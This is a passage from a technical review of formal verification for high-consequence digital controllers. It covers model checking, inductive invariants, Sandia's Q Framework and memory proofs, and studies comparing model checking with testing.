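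4. When no troublesome state remains in Fₖ, add a new formula to the series and carry forward the exclusions that still hold there. If two neighbouring formulas become identical, they are an inductive invariant, and the proof is finished.

Step 3 automates work that earlier needed a person. Plain induction could not prove "never both locked and armed" for the arming controller. IC3 would find the unreachable state that made the proof fail, drop the irrelevant latch from its description, and exclude every state in which the controller is armed with half a code. After a few more such exclusions, the induction succeeds. The resulting invariant is often far shorter than a list of the reachable states, although a short one is not guaranteed to exist.

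### Sandia's memory model

Sandia had a practical reason to measure the limits of these methods. *Exploring formal verification methodology for FPGA-based digital systems* (Hu, 2012) ties the work to the replacement of analog parts with digital ones in programs to extend the life of nuclear weapons. The project examined critical components, including memory.

In *Complete Formal Verification of Stateful Designs for High Consequence Systems*, Hulin and Hu modeled a simple random access memory made up of *words*, each a group of bits with its own address. They required that a read return the value at the given address, that a write change the value at that address and no other, and that stored values stay within range. They ran NuSMV, a model checker based on decision diagrams, on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

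Their first version of the requirements had a separate statement for each value a word could hold, so a 16-bit word needed 65,536 statements. Beyond about 12 words, the check did not finish in reasonable time, and they stopped one run after three days. They then rewrote the requirements to compare one bit at a time, so that the number of statements grew with the number of bits in a word instead of the number of values. With this change, the check worked up to about 600 bits, or 75 bytes, before the run time rose sharply.

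Twelve 16-bit words have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible contents, and 600 bits have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. The same program on the same kind of memory could handle vastly more states once its users had phrased the requirements better. Running time rose with the number of states within each series of runs, but the number of states alone would have been a poor guide to what the tool could do. Even 600 bits is only 75 bytes, and Hulin and Hu note that most modern digital systems have more than 100 bytes of memory.

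They solved this by using the fact that the words of a memory do not interact. With the theorem prover ACL2, they proved that a memory can be split into two smaller ones, and that if both parts meet the requirements, so does the whole. Repeating the split leaves pieces of one word each. According to their poster, *Maintaining Soundness in Hybrid Verification Approaches for Stateful Models*, this replaces one problem of size 2ᴺᴹ, for N words of M bits, with N problems of size 2ᴹ. For 38 words of 16 bits, 2⁶⁰⁸ combinations become 38 × 65,536, or about 2.5 million. The run time grew linearly over the sizes they measured, and they expected this to continue well past the point where the plain check fails. They remark that a theorem prover could have proved the original requirements trivially, with no search, but they wanted a process that engineers could automate.

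The trick depends on the words being independent. If the device also kept a checksum of its whole contents, the words would no longer be independent, and the proof would require another argument. An encryption circuit is even harder to split up, because its designers deliberately make every output bit depend on every input bit. In a poster from the same project, Hu reports that an implementation of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, was too complex to model efficiently in NuSMV.

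### What current model checkers can do

Those measurements are from around 2011, and the tools have improved since. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) describes an international contest for hardware model checkers in which each program had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine with 120 gigabytes of memory. The best program in the main safety track, rIC3, which is built around IC3, solved 274 of 330 problems, proving 175 designs safe and finding a violation in 99. A version of an earlier winner dating from 2020 solved 255.

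The organizers had removed every problem that all the contestants could solve within ten seconds, about a quarter of the collection, so the success rate on everyday designs is probably higher. But memory remains difficult. In the track whose designs include arrays, the usual way to describe a memory, the best program solved only 165 of 310 problems. Across the two tracks that describe designs in whole numbers instead of single bits, 171 of 640 problems were not solved by any contestant.

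A program in the main track also had to back each answer with evidence. For a violation, the evidence is the sequence of inputs that leads to it. For a proof, it is essentially an inductive invariant, which a separate and simpler program can check. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that checking this evidence adds very little work. The check is worthwhile because 9 of 992 proofs and 23 of 833 counterexamples were wrong in the 2025 tracks that worked with single bits.

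### Programs that no general method can check

If programs can use unlimited memory, some checks become impossible in general, however much time is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Then another program, D, could take the text of any program P and use H to determine whether P stops when given its own text. If P stops, D runs forever, and if P runs forever, D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

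This also rules out a universal checker for "never arm". Adding an arming instruction to the end of any program that has none produces a program that arms exactly when the original stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program arms would therefore solve Turing's problem. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the same limit applies to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

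These theorems do not apply to a finite system, because an exhaustive search of its states always ends eventually. Mayo argues that this makes no practical difference for a real system with exponentially many states and no special structure, which he calls "effectively undecidable". The qualification about structure matters because Turing and Rice showed that no single method works for all programs, but did not show that any particular program is beyond proof.

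### Infinite systems with short proofs

If the arming controller has an unlimited counter, the forward search cannot check every state, but the inductive proof holds unchanged because none of its four cases involves the counter.

Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example with a counter in NuSMV that runs from 0 to 1,000,000. A person sees immediately that it will pass 999,999, while the model checker steps through all the values in between. They conclude that model checkers cannot use induction. That claim was already too broad in 2014, since IC3 constructs inductive proofs, though it builds them from bits, without a general representation of a number that keeps increasing.

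*Abstraction* is another way to handle an infinite system. An engineer builds a smaller system that merges many of the original's states into one, and makes sure that every step of the original has a matching step in the smaller version. Suppose a controller keeps an unlimited count of failed attempts but only tests whether the count is zero. Two values, "zero" and "more than zero", are then enough. If the small system can never reach a bad state, the original can't either. But the small system may reach a bad state that the original can't, because merging states can create paths that the original lacks. The engineer then has to split some of the merged states. Clarke and colleagues have surveyed how abstraction extended model checking from finite systems to some with infinitely many states.

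Systems with deadlines can be reduced exactly to a finite number of cases if they are modeled as timed automata. A *timed automaton* is a finite-state machine with real-valued clocks that all run at the same speed and can only be reset or compared with whole numbers. If a machine has one clock and never compares it with anything above 5, the clock has infinitely many possible readings, but every comparison gives the same result for 2.3 as for 2.7. Only 12 cases matter: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With several clocks, the cases must also record which clock will reach its next whole number first. The number of cases then grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but it stays finite. The reduction depends on small details of the definition. If the machine can also pause its clocks and restart them from where they stopped, no algorithm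 can decide in general which states it can reach.

### A thermostat with real-valued temperature

Most physical quantities do not reduce to a dozen cases. Hulette, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) proved in *Theorem-Proving Analysis of Digital Control Logic Interacting with Continuous Dynamics* that a digital thermostat keeps an object's temperature within certain bounds. They used Coq, a program that checks proofs people write. Mayo, a co-author, gives the equations in his slides.

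Let T be the temperature above the surroundings. At each whole number of time units *n* the thermostat compares T with a threshold T*. If T is lower, it gives a pulse of heat that raises the temperature at once by H. Until the next comparison, the object cools at a rate α:

> T(t) = (T(n) + H · θ(T* − T(n))) · e^(−α(t − n)), for n < t ≤ n + 1

Here θ is the fraction of a pulse that the thermostat delivers. The model requires θ to be either 1 or 0 only when T is more than a small margin ε below or above the threshold. Within the margin, θ may be anything from 0 to 1.

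The margin exists because of what Lamport called Buridan's Principle. As far as anyone knows, the behavior of a physical device depends continuously on its starting conditions. If one temperature leads to a full pulse and a slightly higher one to none, then some temperature in between leaves the circuit without a settled output when its time is up. A model with a perfect comparator therefore describes a device that nobody can build.

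The claim is that if T starts between two limits A and B, it stays between them, provided that B ≥ T* + ε + H and 0 < A ≤ min(H/(e^α − 1), (T* − ε)e^(−α)). The proof is by induction on *n*, with the hypothesis that T(n) lies between A and B.

- For the lower limit, suppose first that T(n) is below T* − ε. The object gets a full pulse, so after a unit of cooling it is still at (A + H)e^(−α) or more, which is at least A by the first condition on A. If T(n) is T* − ε or higher, the object can go without heat, because even then it cools to no less than (T* − ε)e^(−α), which is at least A by the second condition.
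- For the upper limit, suppose that T(n) is at most T* + ε. Even a full pulse takes it no higher than T* + ε + H, which is at most B. If T(n) is higher than T* + ε, no heat arrives and the object only cools.

In a made-up example where the threshold is 30 degrees, the margin is 1 degree, the pulse is 10 degrees and the object loses a fifth of its excess heat per time unit, the temperature stays between 23.2 and 41 degrees above the surroundings. The proof covers every real temperature in the range, unlimited time, and every output the comparator could give within the margin. No search could list all these cases. The proof also avoids rounding errors, because the authors reasoned in Coq from the rules that real numbers obey instead of approximating the numbers digitally.

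They chose the example for its simplicity. It has a single quantity, and its cooling follows a formula that one can write down, but somebody still had to think of A and B. Half a pulse also does no harm at a temperature where either a full pulse or none would be fine. The same principle applies to an arming circuit when its sensors turn a continuous acceleration into a yes-or-no signal, but there half a signal is not acceptable. Designers can give the circuit more time to settle, which makes an undecided signal very rare but never impossible.

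Other researchers have since gone somewhat further. Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues verified a temperature controller for a model with two interacting bodies, and designed the controller around the invariant they wanted to prove. Peng and Greenstreet, in *Integrating SMT with Theorem Proving for Analog/Mixed-Signal Circuit Verification*, combined an automatic solver with induction to show that a signal-synchronizing circuit always settles into its correct mode. Both systems are still small, and people supplied the central idea of each proof.

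### Compact structure

The thermostat has a short proof even though it has infinitely many states, while a good model checker could not handle a memory of only 100 bytes until two people noticed that its words were independent. A better condition than finiteness is therefore compact structure that a proof method can exploit, such as a small decision diagram, a short inductive invariant, or a division into parts that do not interact.

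Applying this condition is harder than counting states. The structure may suit one method and not another, as with the two directions of search, and it may exist without anyone having found it. A check that runs out of time therefore doesn't show that the system has no short proof. Engineers can improve their chances by building in this structure, and Mayo recommends designing systems from the start to be analyzable. The arming controller's record of code progress is one such design choice. Training a neural network adjusts its numbers to improve its answers, but doesn't ordinarily favor numbers that make a proof short.

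## Controlled comparisons of exhaustive checking with testing

Random inputs to the arming controller would have an even chance of exposing the faulty reset after about 720 attempts. Many faults are far rarer, so exhaustive checking should have a large advantage on a small system. Several groups have measured this advantage by running model checkers and tests on the same designs. Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues (2012), in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties*, report two such experiments from a one-year project at Sandia. They invented both problems but based them on ones they had met in Sandia's work.

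### Circuits that recognize one bit string

The first experiment imitates a stronglink, the safety switch that opens only for one pattern of pulses. The pulses are written as bits, and the circuit must accept one string and reject all others, as a password checker does. Ruthruff and colleagues evolved circuits for strings of up to 64 bits using genetic programming, which varies and recombines candidate designs and keeps the better ones. The method produced perfect circuits for short strings. For long strings, the circuits accepted some wrong strings as well as the right one, with an error rate below 1%.

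They ran the model checker NuSMV on more than 7,000 of these circuits. It proved every sound circuit correct, and for every faulty one it produced a string that the circuit wrongly accepted. They also tried 1,000 random strings on each faulty 32-bit circuit, and none exposed a fault.

The faulty circuits must have wrongly accepted far fewer than 1% of all strings, because a circuit that wrongly accepts 1% passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If a circuit wrongly accepts one string in 10,000, which is still some 430,000 strings, the tests expose it less than 10% of the time. If it accepts a single wrong string, the chance of exposing it is 1,000 in 2³², or about 2 in 10 million. Ruthruff and colleagues do not report how many wrong strings the faulty circuits accepted, but if each accepted only a few, random testing was very unlikely to expose the faults.

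A thousand tests is also very few. At a million per second, a computer could try all 4.3 billion 32-bit strings in about 72 minutes and find every fault without a model checker. Trying every 64-bit string is impractical, so the model checker has a real advantage there. NuSMV's decision diagram for a single 64-bit string needs only 64 checks of individual bits, because any wrong bit leads straight to "no".

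Part of the perfect score has no reported independent check. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding it to the circuit, but Ruthruff and colleagues describe no second method for establishing that the circuits judged sound really were. The circuits were also simple. They were feed-forward, with signals passing through once and no loops, so they had no memory and no long sequences of states to explore. Ruthruff and colleagues say that this makes them reminiscent of neural networks. The resemblance is only in the layout, since these circuits work on single bits and their whole specification fits in one sentence.

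The project set out to improve *fuzz testing*, which feeds a program random inputs, and proofs about the circuits could help. If a proof shows that a circuit accepts a 64-bit string only when ten particular bits have certain values, testers can fix those bits at those values and vary the rest, which makes the search about a thousand times smaller.

### Twenty intrusions counted as two

The second experiment concerns an alarm system with two sensors that add to a shared count of intrusions. The designers of a real alarm system at Sandia had found a *race condition* in it, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. One sensor could overwrite the other's update, so the system reported too few intrusions.

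Suppose that a sensor records an intrusion in two steps: it reads the count, then writes back a number one higher. If each sensor detects ten intrusions, the count should end at 20. It can end at 2:

1. Sensor 1 reads 0.
2. Sensor 2 records nine intrusions, which brings the count to 9.
3. Sensor 1 writes 1 and so erases all nine.
4. Sensor 2 reads 1 for its tenth intrusion.
5. Sensor 1 records its other nine intrusions, which brings the count to 10.
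6. Sensor 2 writes 2.

The count cannot end below 2. The sensor that writes last is recording its tenth intrusion, so it read the count after its own nine earlier writes. The count is at least 1 after any write, so the last write sets it to at least 2.

Ruthruff and colleagues built a model of the alarm for SPIN, a model checker that visits states one by one. Running on a single processor, SPIN found the worst case, a count of 2, within a few minutes. They also ran ten million random simulations on the same computer, which took about an hour, and the lowest count in those runs was 9.

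The two-step version shows why. Its 40 steps can occur in about 138 billion orders, and only eight of these end in a count of 2. If all orders were equally likely, ten million simulations would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of including any of the eight, and reaching an even chance would take about 50 days at Sandia's speed. But many orders lead to the same state, and the two sensors and the counter together have fewer than a million possible combinations of values.

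The simulations did expose the fault, though, because any count below 20 is wrong. In the two-step version, a random order gives the correct count only about once in 750,000 runs, so a single simulation would almost certainly have revealed the fault. (In a real building, where intrusions seldom coincide, it would appear much less often.) But random simulation did not show how large the error could get. That matters for an alarm, since an operator might treat two intrusions very differently from nine, but it is a narrower failure than missing the fault altogether.

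### Two teams on the same flight-control logic

Engineers usually choose tests deliberately rather than at random. The Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a comparison in which one team wrote tests for the flight-control program of an unmanned aircraft and another used model checking on the same program. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* gives the account of Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that did the model checking. Storm's *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (2009) gives the account of Lockheed Martin, which built the software and did the testing. The teams communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer, so that neither would influence the other.

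They examined the redundancy management logic, which compares the readings of three identical sensors and decides which to trust. It works almost entirely with yes-or-no values and short lists of options, which is why Rockwell Collins picked it. The model-checking team turned the written requirements into 62 properties and checked them with NuSMV, one component at a time:

| Component | Reachable states | Properties | Errors found |
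|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 48 | 5 |
| Failure processing | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 6 | 3 |
| Reset manager | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 8 | 4 |

The testing team worked from the same requirements and found no errors. According to Storm, testing took 60% of the total effort and model checking took 40%.

The count of 12 to 0 overstates the difference. Lockheed Martin graded four of the errors as severity 3 and two as severity 4, on a scale where only severities 1 and 2 affect the safety of flight. Two others led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three concerned requirements that the demonstration software did not yet implement. A test of a missing feature ought to fail at once, so the testers probably had no tests for those three. Both Miller and Storm write that the testing was not comprehensive, and Storm estimates that comprehensive testing would probably have found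 both severity 4 errors and one of the severity 3 errors. Only model checking was likely to find the other three graded errors. According to both accounts, the errors tended to involve intermittent failures, nearly simultaneous failures, or particular sequences of failures, which are hard to produce in a test.

The effort figures are probably fair to the testers. The model-checking hours include diagnosing errors, correcting the models and requirements, and checking again, while the testing hours cover only writing, running and correcting the tests. But Storm's hours are for recurring work, so they presumably exclude the work Rockwell Collins did to extend its software to translate Lockheed Martin's diagrams for NuSMV. About a quarter of the model-checking effort went into preparation, partly because nobody had designed the models for analysis. The result is also more credible because Storm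 works for the company whose tests found nothing.

The program's second phase examined a component that relies heavily on decimal numbers to calculate commands for six control surfaces from a matrix and 32 other numerical inputs. Rockwell Collins could check it only after converting the decimals into a less precise form. The team found five errors this way and could confirm each by simulation, but because of the lost precision, a successful check no longer proved that the original component was correct.

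### Tests that search for a violation

Testing does much better when a program directs it toward a violation. In *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019) used 11 models that an aerospace and defense company had prepared for evaluating verification tools. The company had planted faults of kinds it knew from experience. The models came with 92 requirements, and for each one the researchers wrote a formula that measures how close a run comes to breaking it. Their test program starts from a random input, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the run comes closer to a violation, and repeats this 150 times. They ran the program 30 times for each requirement and compared it with QVTrace, a commercial model checker whose maker employs two of the paper's authors.

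The guided tests found violations of 40 requirements. The model checker, QVTrace, found 23 of these and no others. It missed five because they were in an autopilot it could not translate, and the other 12 because it could examine only a limited number of steps and the violations came later. In a model of two connected water tanks, for example, it got no further than 260 steps, while the violations appeared at around 500 and 1,000. It found them after Nejati and colleagues made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together.

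The results were very different from these totals for the model most like arming logic, a finite-state machine that switches an aircraft to autopilot if the pilot seems to have lost control. QVTrace found violations of six of its 13 requirements and proved the other seven, taking less than a second per requirement on average. The guided tests also found all six violations, but two of them turned up in only one run out of 30, after nearly two hours of testing for each requirement. A team that had stopped after ten runs would probably have missed both. For the seven requirements that hold, the tests found no violations but could not prove that none existed.

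Across all the models, QVTrace proved 41 of the 92 requirements. Neither method settled 11 others, including the two for a small neural network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The tests found no violation in the network, and QVTrace stopped after 33 minutes on one requirement and 14 on the other without completing a single step of its search.

The largest recent comparison also favors testing for finding bugs. Beyer and Lemberger (2025), in *Six years later*, combined the results of two international competitions on 1,173 C programs, each with a known bug. Every tool had 15 minutes per program. The best test generator exposed 964 bugs and the best model checker 667. But almost all the test generators now use formal methods, for instance to find inputs that reach unexplored parts of a program. PRTest, which tests at random, exposed only 293. Sandia's experiments therefore compared model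 checking with a weak form of testing, although fewer of the stronger tools existed in 2012. Beyer and Lemberger counted only bugs found, so a model checker got no credit for being able to prove that a program has none.

Testing's recent advantage may not extend to concurrency errors, the kind that caused the alarm's fault. Beyer and Lemberger left out concurrent programs. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues had people test and analyze a prototype control program for a Mars rover, in which several processes run at once. They planted real bugs from the program's own history and collected nearly 400 hours of data on how people used three kinds of advanced tool, with a control group that used ordinary testing. They expected these bugs to favor testing, since the developers had already found them once.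 They still conclude that advanced tools can outperform testing on concurrency errors, but caution that the results do not generalize.

### Where the properties came from

In all these comparisons, someone had specified what the model checker should look for. For the bit strings, this took one sentence. For the alarm, Ruthruff and colleagues already knew about the race condition and built the model by hand to include it. An engineer who had not suspected the fault might have modeled each update as a single step, and SPIN would then have reported that the count was always correct. Ruthruff and colleagues warn that a hand-built model can omit something important, and that security properties are often harder to express than ordinary reliability properties.

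Lockheed Martin's software came with written requirements, but Storm still lists their completeness among the obvious gaps, asking whether the properties "adequately characterize the system". The testers relied on the same requirements, so this weakness is not specific to model checking, and both teams could have missed the same error.

Writing the requirements precisely can expose errors before any check begins. Miller describes an earlier project in which Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International wrote a formal description of a microprocessor's instructions. Two errors in its microcode were found only because the developers had to resolve ambiguities in the informal description to write the formal one. Rockwell Collins had also planted two subtle errors to test the proof process, and SRI found both while completing the proofs.

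## Case reports: verified controllers at Sandia

The flight-control models were slower to check because nobody had designed them for analysis. Sandia's engineers try to avoid this by designing controllers for analysis from the start. Armstrong and colleagues write on their poster that engineers usually finish a design and then try to prove it correct, but could instead start with a model simple enough to prove and add detail only in ways that preserve the proof.

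### From Word documents to C code

Much of this work goes through the Q Framework, a set of programs that Sandia began developing in 2017. Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Q*, describe how their team uses it. System designers write the requirements in English, in Microsoft Word, and give each one an identifier. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. An analyst draws a state machine from the documents in Stateflow, a commercial program for diagrams of states and transitions.
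2. The analyst writes the requirements as formulas in temporal logic and labels each formula with the identifier of its requirement.
3. Q translates the diagram and the formulas for NuSMV, which checks them against every reachable state. If a formula fails, Q turns the counterexample into a test case that the designers can replay in Stateflow.
4. Software engineers write the controller's program in the language C. Q generates a contract for each function, and Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs, tries to prove that the function fulfils it.
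5. Q reports the status of each requirement in the original Word document.

No tool can check the diagram or the formulas against the Word document, because English isn't precise enough for a program to make the comparison. The analysts also look at the C code when they draw the diagram, which saves time but can lead them to copy a programmer's misreading of the document into the model they use to find such errors.

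Checking a diagram with NuSMV is fairly common at Sandia. Smith writes in *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation* that circuit designers there typically draw a component's core behavior in a tool such as Stateflow and then run a model checker on it. The proof about the C code is less common, and the team still did it by hand in 2017, according to *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, 2017).

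### Two requirements for a coffee maker

Pollard and colleagues explain Q with a coffee maker that has three states: Ready, Confirm and Brewing. A coin takes it from Ready to Confirm, where the customer can confirm the order or cancel it. Brewing takes two ticks of a clock, which the machine counts in a variable called *brew*. The machine then dispenses the coffee and returns to Ready. The customer can also cancel during brewing, which returns the machine to Confirm, but only while *brew* is less than 2.

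One requirement is that the machine never goes back to Confirm when the coffee is done. In temporal logic:

> AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2)

AG means "in every state on every path", and the exclamation mark means "not", so this is an invariant like the one for the arming controller. If *brew* starts at 0, the machine can be in Ready or Confirm with *brew* at 0 or 1, and in Brewing with *brew* at 0, 1 or 2. The forbidden combination is not among these seven, so the requirement holds. If an engineer forgot the condition on cancelling, NuSMV would find the violating sequence "coin, confirm, tick, tick, cancel".

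The other requirement is that after a coin, the machine eventually dispenses coffee. Pollard and colleagues write it as "coin -> EF (state = ready)", where EF means that some path leads to the ready state. NuSMV evaluates the formula in the start state, and the coffee maker starts in Ready, so the formula is already true there. Even if NuSMV checked it in every state, a machine that let customers cancel but never finished brewing would pass. This is only an illustration in a paper, but it shows how easily a formula can require less than the English sentence beside it, and in a real project Q would mark the requirement as satisfied.

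### Proving that the program follows the model

Results from checking the model apply to the device only if the device's program follows the model. To connect the two, engineers give Q a table that matches each state of the model with a condition on the program's variables. Each transition in the model then becomes a contract requiring that if the variables match the old state when the function starts, they match the new state when it ends. Q also adds a requirement that the function have no other behaviors. If Frama-C proves all the contracts, the program refines the model, meaning it does only what the model allows.

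In the arming controller, the contract for the function that handles RESET would require *p*, *e* and *a* all to be 0 afterwards, unless the controller is locked. If the model is right but the programmer forgets to clear *a*, NuSMV finds no error because it checks only the model. Frama-C checks the code, so it cannot prove the contract.

Hardware inputs complicate this because hardware can change the value in an input register at any moment. When a function ends, the register may hold a different value from the one the function acted on. Q therefore adds *ghost variables*, which exist only for the proof and record each value the program reads.

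The connection between the model and the program preserves safety properties but not liveness properties. NuSMV can prove that the model eventually does something, but extending this proof to the program would require assuming that every component gets its turn, which Pollard and colleagues leave to future work. For a weapon, the "never" half of the always/never rule could be proven for the code, but the "always" half only for the model. Adding a deadline would probably not fix this, since Q lets a component pause for any number of steps.

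### What designers and programmers give up

The proofs can run automatically only because designers and programmers accept several restrictions:

- An arrow in a statechart can cross only one level of nesting at a time, and a signal exists only inside the box that creates it. Armstrong and colleagues adopted both rules to simplify the exact meaning of the diagrams.
- Variables in the model hold only yes-or-no values, whole numbers or items from a fixed list.
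- The program reaches the hardware only through separate functions, whose contracts Q assumes to be true.
- Each function performs at most one action that is observable from outside, such as writing to a hardware register once. Frama-C compares only the situations before and after a function, so a function that switched an output on and off again could look as if it had done nothing.
- The functions that respond to messages contain no loops. Pollard (2024), in *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C*, describes a program with one endless loop that reads a message and calls the right function. Without loops, each function has a finite number of paths, and Q can list them all.

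Q must also handle choices that C leaves to the compiler. If a program adds the results of two functions, and each function also prints something, C might not specify which prints first. Q rewrites the program in a restricted form of C that fixes the order.

The assumed contracts are the weakest point in this list, and Pollard and colleagues acknowledge that they could introduce errors into the specification. Suppose a contract states that writing 0 to a register turns the arming output off, but on the actual chip it turns the output on. Every proof would still succeed, but the device would turn the output on when it should turn it off.

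A controller with a few dozen states can be written within all these rules, but many other programs cannot. As of 2024, Pollard still listed decimal arithmetic, operations on individual bits, and scale among the challenges. A program that runs a neural network normally consists of loops over decimal numbers, so it would break two of the rules.

### The cost of flattening

Engineers usually draw a controller as several small machines that run in parallel. Before the check, Q merges them into one flat machine with a state for each combination. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a gate that is open or closed and a card reader that is ready, reading or accepting. With the power on, there are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. Only three can occur, because the gate opens only when the reader accepts a card, and the reader resets when someone pushes through the gate. The power-off state brings the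 total to four.

Machines that interact less do not restrict each other in this way, so the flat machine grows exponentially with their number. Pollard and colleagues report that this growth is often a practical problem even for relatively small models with more than two or three parallel parts, and that the file for NuSMV may be many gigabytes. NuSMV's decision diagrams are little help when the file describing the machine is itself that large.

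Pollard and colleagues accept this drawback because flattening is simple, which makes them confident the translation is correct. They sometimes leave part of the merging to NuSMV, which can then run faster. For large models, they split the system by hand and check each part under assumptions about the others. They also track those assumptions by hand, so a wrong one could go unnoticed.

### A waveform generator for any pattern

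Model checking was not enough for a waveform generator that Sandia was putting into production around 2016. *Verification by way of refinement*, by Johnson-Freyd, Hulette and Ariola, describes the generator as a circuit that stores a pattern in memory and later plays it as a timed signal.

They first modeled the generator in TLA+, a specification language based on a temporal logic by Lamport. The model had four variables: the memory, the output, a ready flag and a status. Among other things, they required that a reset is possible in every state, that the generator accepts commands exactly when it is ready and its status is valid, and that whenever it is not ready, it eventually becomes ready. They then wrote two more detailed versions, one in which a command takes several steps and another in which the generator plays a pattern piece by piece instead of all at once.

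The TLA+ model checker confirmed the properties, but only after the team had replaced "any pattern" with a finite set of patterns. If the set has three patterns, the result covers only a generator that stores those three. A fourth would probably behave no differently, since the model mostly copies patterns without using their contents, but someone would still have to argue this separately. The model checker also output no justification for its results, so the team's confidence in them depended entirely on the checker being correct.

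The team therefore rebuilt the logic in Coq, the proof checker that their colleagues used for the thermostat. There they could prove the properties by induction for every set of patterns and every memory size, much as one short proof covers arming codes of every length. They also combined the two detailed versions without writing a third from scratch. A state of the combined model is a pair of states, one from each version, that correspond to the same state of the basic model.

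The proofs in Coq took more human work, because someone had to supply the induction hypotheses. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues believe that a model checker built into Coq could have proved many of the properties more or less automatically. They report that writing the specification made the team consider details early that would otherwise have come up only during programming or testing. They estimate that the time saved later justified the effort, but they don't say how many hours were involved. The proofs cover only the model, and the team had not yet proved that the finished circuit matches it.

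### A memory in pieces

Hulin and Hu's method of splitting a memory into words is sound only if the pieces together behave exactly like the whole. To prove this equivalence in ACL2, they first defined how to read and write a split memory. If the split comes after the first *m* words, a read of address *a* goes to address *a* of the first piece when *a* is less than *m*, and to address *a* − *m* of the second piece otherwise. They proved that these reads and writes have the same effect as those on the original memory, and that joining the pieces restores it.

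They call the whole verification complete because it covers every address and every value and, unlike a bounded search, has no limit on the number of steps. However, the memory was a model that they had written themselves, and its rules nearly repeat the requirements. One rule makes a write replace the value at one address and leave the rest alone, and the matching requirement demands the same. Such a check is unlikely to find a mistake, so the case is better evidence about scale than about finding errors. (Hulin and Hu call their requirements for reading and writing liveness properties, but each concerns only the next state, which makes them safety properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition.)

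The method also depends on recognizing that a design can be split. Hulin and Hu hoped to build a program that would do this automatically. They thought that most systems, especially high-consequence ones, mix control and data in ways that make the two very hard to separate.

### Lucid designs and old ones

In *Formal Methods*, a statement of Sandia's research needs for universities, Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) write that verification "relies heavily on the lucidity and the transparency of the design itself" and that applying an arbitrary technique to an arbitrary design is "doomed to failure". They equate this failure with undecidability, though for a finite controller the difficulty is only the practical one Mayo described.

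Johnson-Freyd and colleagues write that verifying a system after the fact is very difficult, and that work was still under way on some Sandia systems first deployed 30 years earlier. Those systems date from the mid-1980s, when digital components had little memory by today's standards, so size alone is probably not the obstacle. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to specifications. A program can be correct only with respect to a specification, and proving anything important about a system requires one that is both accurate and manageable. For an old program, engineers may have to reconstruct the specification. Armstrong and colleagues describe starting with a partial one that covers the program's functions but not its safety properties, then repeatedly revising it and trying to prove that the program satisfies it.

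For new systems, Morris Wright and colleagues want an unbroken chain of proofs. A model of each device must refine the model of the whole system, and the C code must refine the model of the device. CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then translates the C code into the binary that the processor runs. The chain still has gaps because CompCert's proof does not cover the preprocessor, the linker or the standard C library, all of which can affect the final program. Some of the hardware around the processor also lacked the layered specifications the method needs, because nobody had yet written them. Engineers instead translated the system specification by hand into assertions about the circuit and checked these with a model checker or random tests.

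### What the published cases leave out

Pollard and colleagues report that about ten people at Sandia use Q, working with several small groups on several embedded systems. They do not name the systems or give the number of states, requirements or errors found, so an outsider cannot tell whether Q has caught serious mistakes or mainly confirmed designs that were already sound. Storm, by contrast, broke down the effort in the flight-control study by subtask and attributed 25% of it to rework, such as fixing counterexamples and running the analysis again.

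The people who built the tools also wrote the reports and chose which cases to publish. A project that gave up on verification would probably not have produced a paper, so the reports cannot show how often the method fails. They also cannot show what ordinary reviews and testing would have found in the same designs. Sandia did compare methods in the 2012 experiments by Ruthruff and colleagues, but on invented problems. The most credible statements in the reports are probably the unflattering ones, such as those about the enormous files and the old systems that remained unverified.

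Some of the evidence is open to inspection. In *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues ran an early version of the workflow on example models and code. Some of these violated their requirements, and verification failed on those as expected. This test is useful because a tool that approved everything would also approve every correct design. But it covers only faults that the team had put there and knew about.

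The public record has grown little since. The newest publications on Sandia National Laboratories' *Digital Foundations & Mathematics* page, last updated in April 2025, date from 2024 and mostly concern tools and theory, such as compiling concurrent programs and analyzing rounding errors. In 2017, Armstrong and colleagues listed Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment as a collaborator interested in statecharts of this kind, but they described no British controller.

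### Whether such designs are sturdier than their proofs

Sandia engineers Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015) hypothesize in *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints* that designs built under the constraints of formal methods also withstand failures that nobody foresaw. They compare such designs to living things, which adaptation and selection have made stable without any proof.

One of their examples is the C compiler CompCert. Random tests found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers but none in CompCert's core. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the tests looked for translation errors, and CompCert's developers had already proved that the core translates programs correctly. The testers did find errors in parts of CompCert that had no proof at the time, which, if anything, counts against the hypothesis.

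A drone called SMACCMPilot fits the hypothesis better. Its programmers used a language that rules out certain memory errors, and people called the software "unhackable" after extensive attempts to break into it failed. Since attackers can exploit many things besides memory errors, the software may well have been more secure than the language alone guaranteed. But the attacks were only tests, and a better attacker might have found a way in.

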